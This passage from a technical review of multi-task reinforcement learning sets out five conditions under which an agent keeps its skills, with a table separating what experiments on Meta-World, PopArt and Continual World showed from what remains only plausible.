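Such a policy exists only if the agent can tell the tasks apart wherever they require different actions, and if its network is large enough to represent the right behaviour for all of them. Every task must also stay in the training data, because removing a task gives it a weight of zero in the average return.

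Comparable returns across tasks matter because training never reaches the exact maximum. Suppose an agent's average return over ten tasks is 1 point below the best possible. One task could then be 10 points below its own best, which is a loss of 1 per cent of the skill if that task's best return is 1,000, but all of it if the best return is 10.

An agent can keep its skills even when its tasks share no structure, since tasks with no situations in common separate into independent problems. Shared structure makes joint training better than training separate agents, because the shared layers can learn something useful to several tasks.

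The evidence for these conditions is uneven.

| Condition | Experiments that varied it | Still only plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Every task stays in the data | Skills collapsed on Meta-World when a scheduler cut practice on solved tasks; known robot-arm jobs survived when the arm practised them from the start | How little practice is enough for a given skill |
| Returns are on comparable scales | PopArt raised joint scores on Atari and Continual World | That rescaling protects skills already learned, as well as helping agents learn them |
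| The agent can identify the task | Separate heads solved mazes that defeated a single head; 3RL inferred the task from recent experience | That inference still works when tasks look alike for most of an episode |
| The network has enough capacity | Wider critics helped on Meta-World, and larger regularised critics helped on humanoid tasks | That extra capacity prevents forgetting in joint training, and that more tasks preserve plasticity |
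| The tasks share structure | Well-chosen groups of Meta-World tasks reached 94 per cent success, random groups 58 | Which kinds of similarity matter |

Most of these experiments measured how well agents had learned by the end of training, and few tracked whether a skill had peaked earlier and then declined. The conditions also interact. Nauman and colleagues found that a larger critic helped only when it had normalisation layers, and other results showed that separate heads became useful only in a large enough network. An agent that meets four of the five conditions can still do badly, as the joint agent on Continual World seems to have done. It trained on data from all ten tasks, with a separate head for each and, with PopArt, rescaled returns, but its critic was small.
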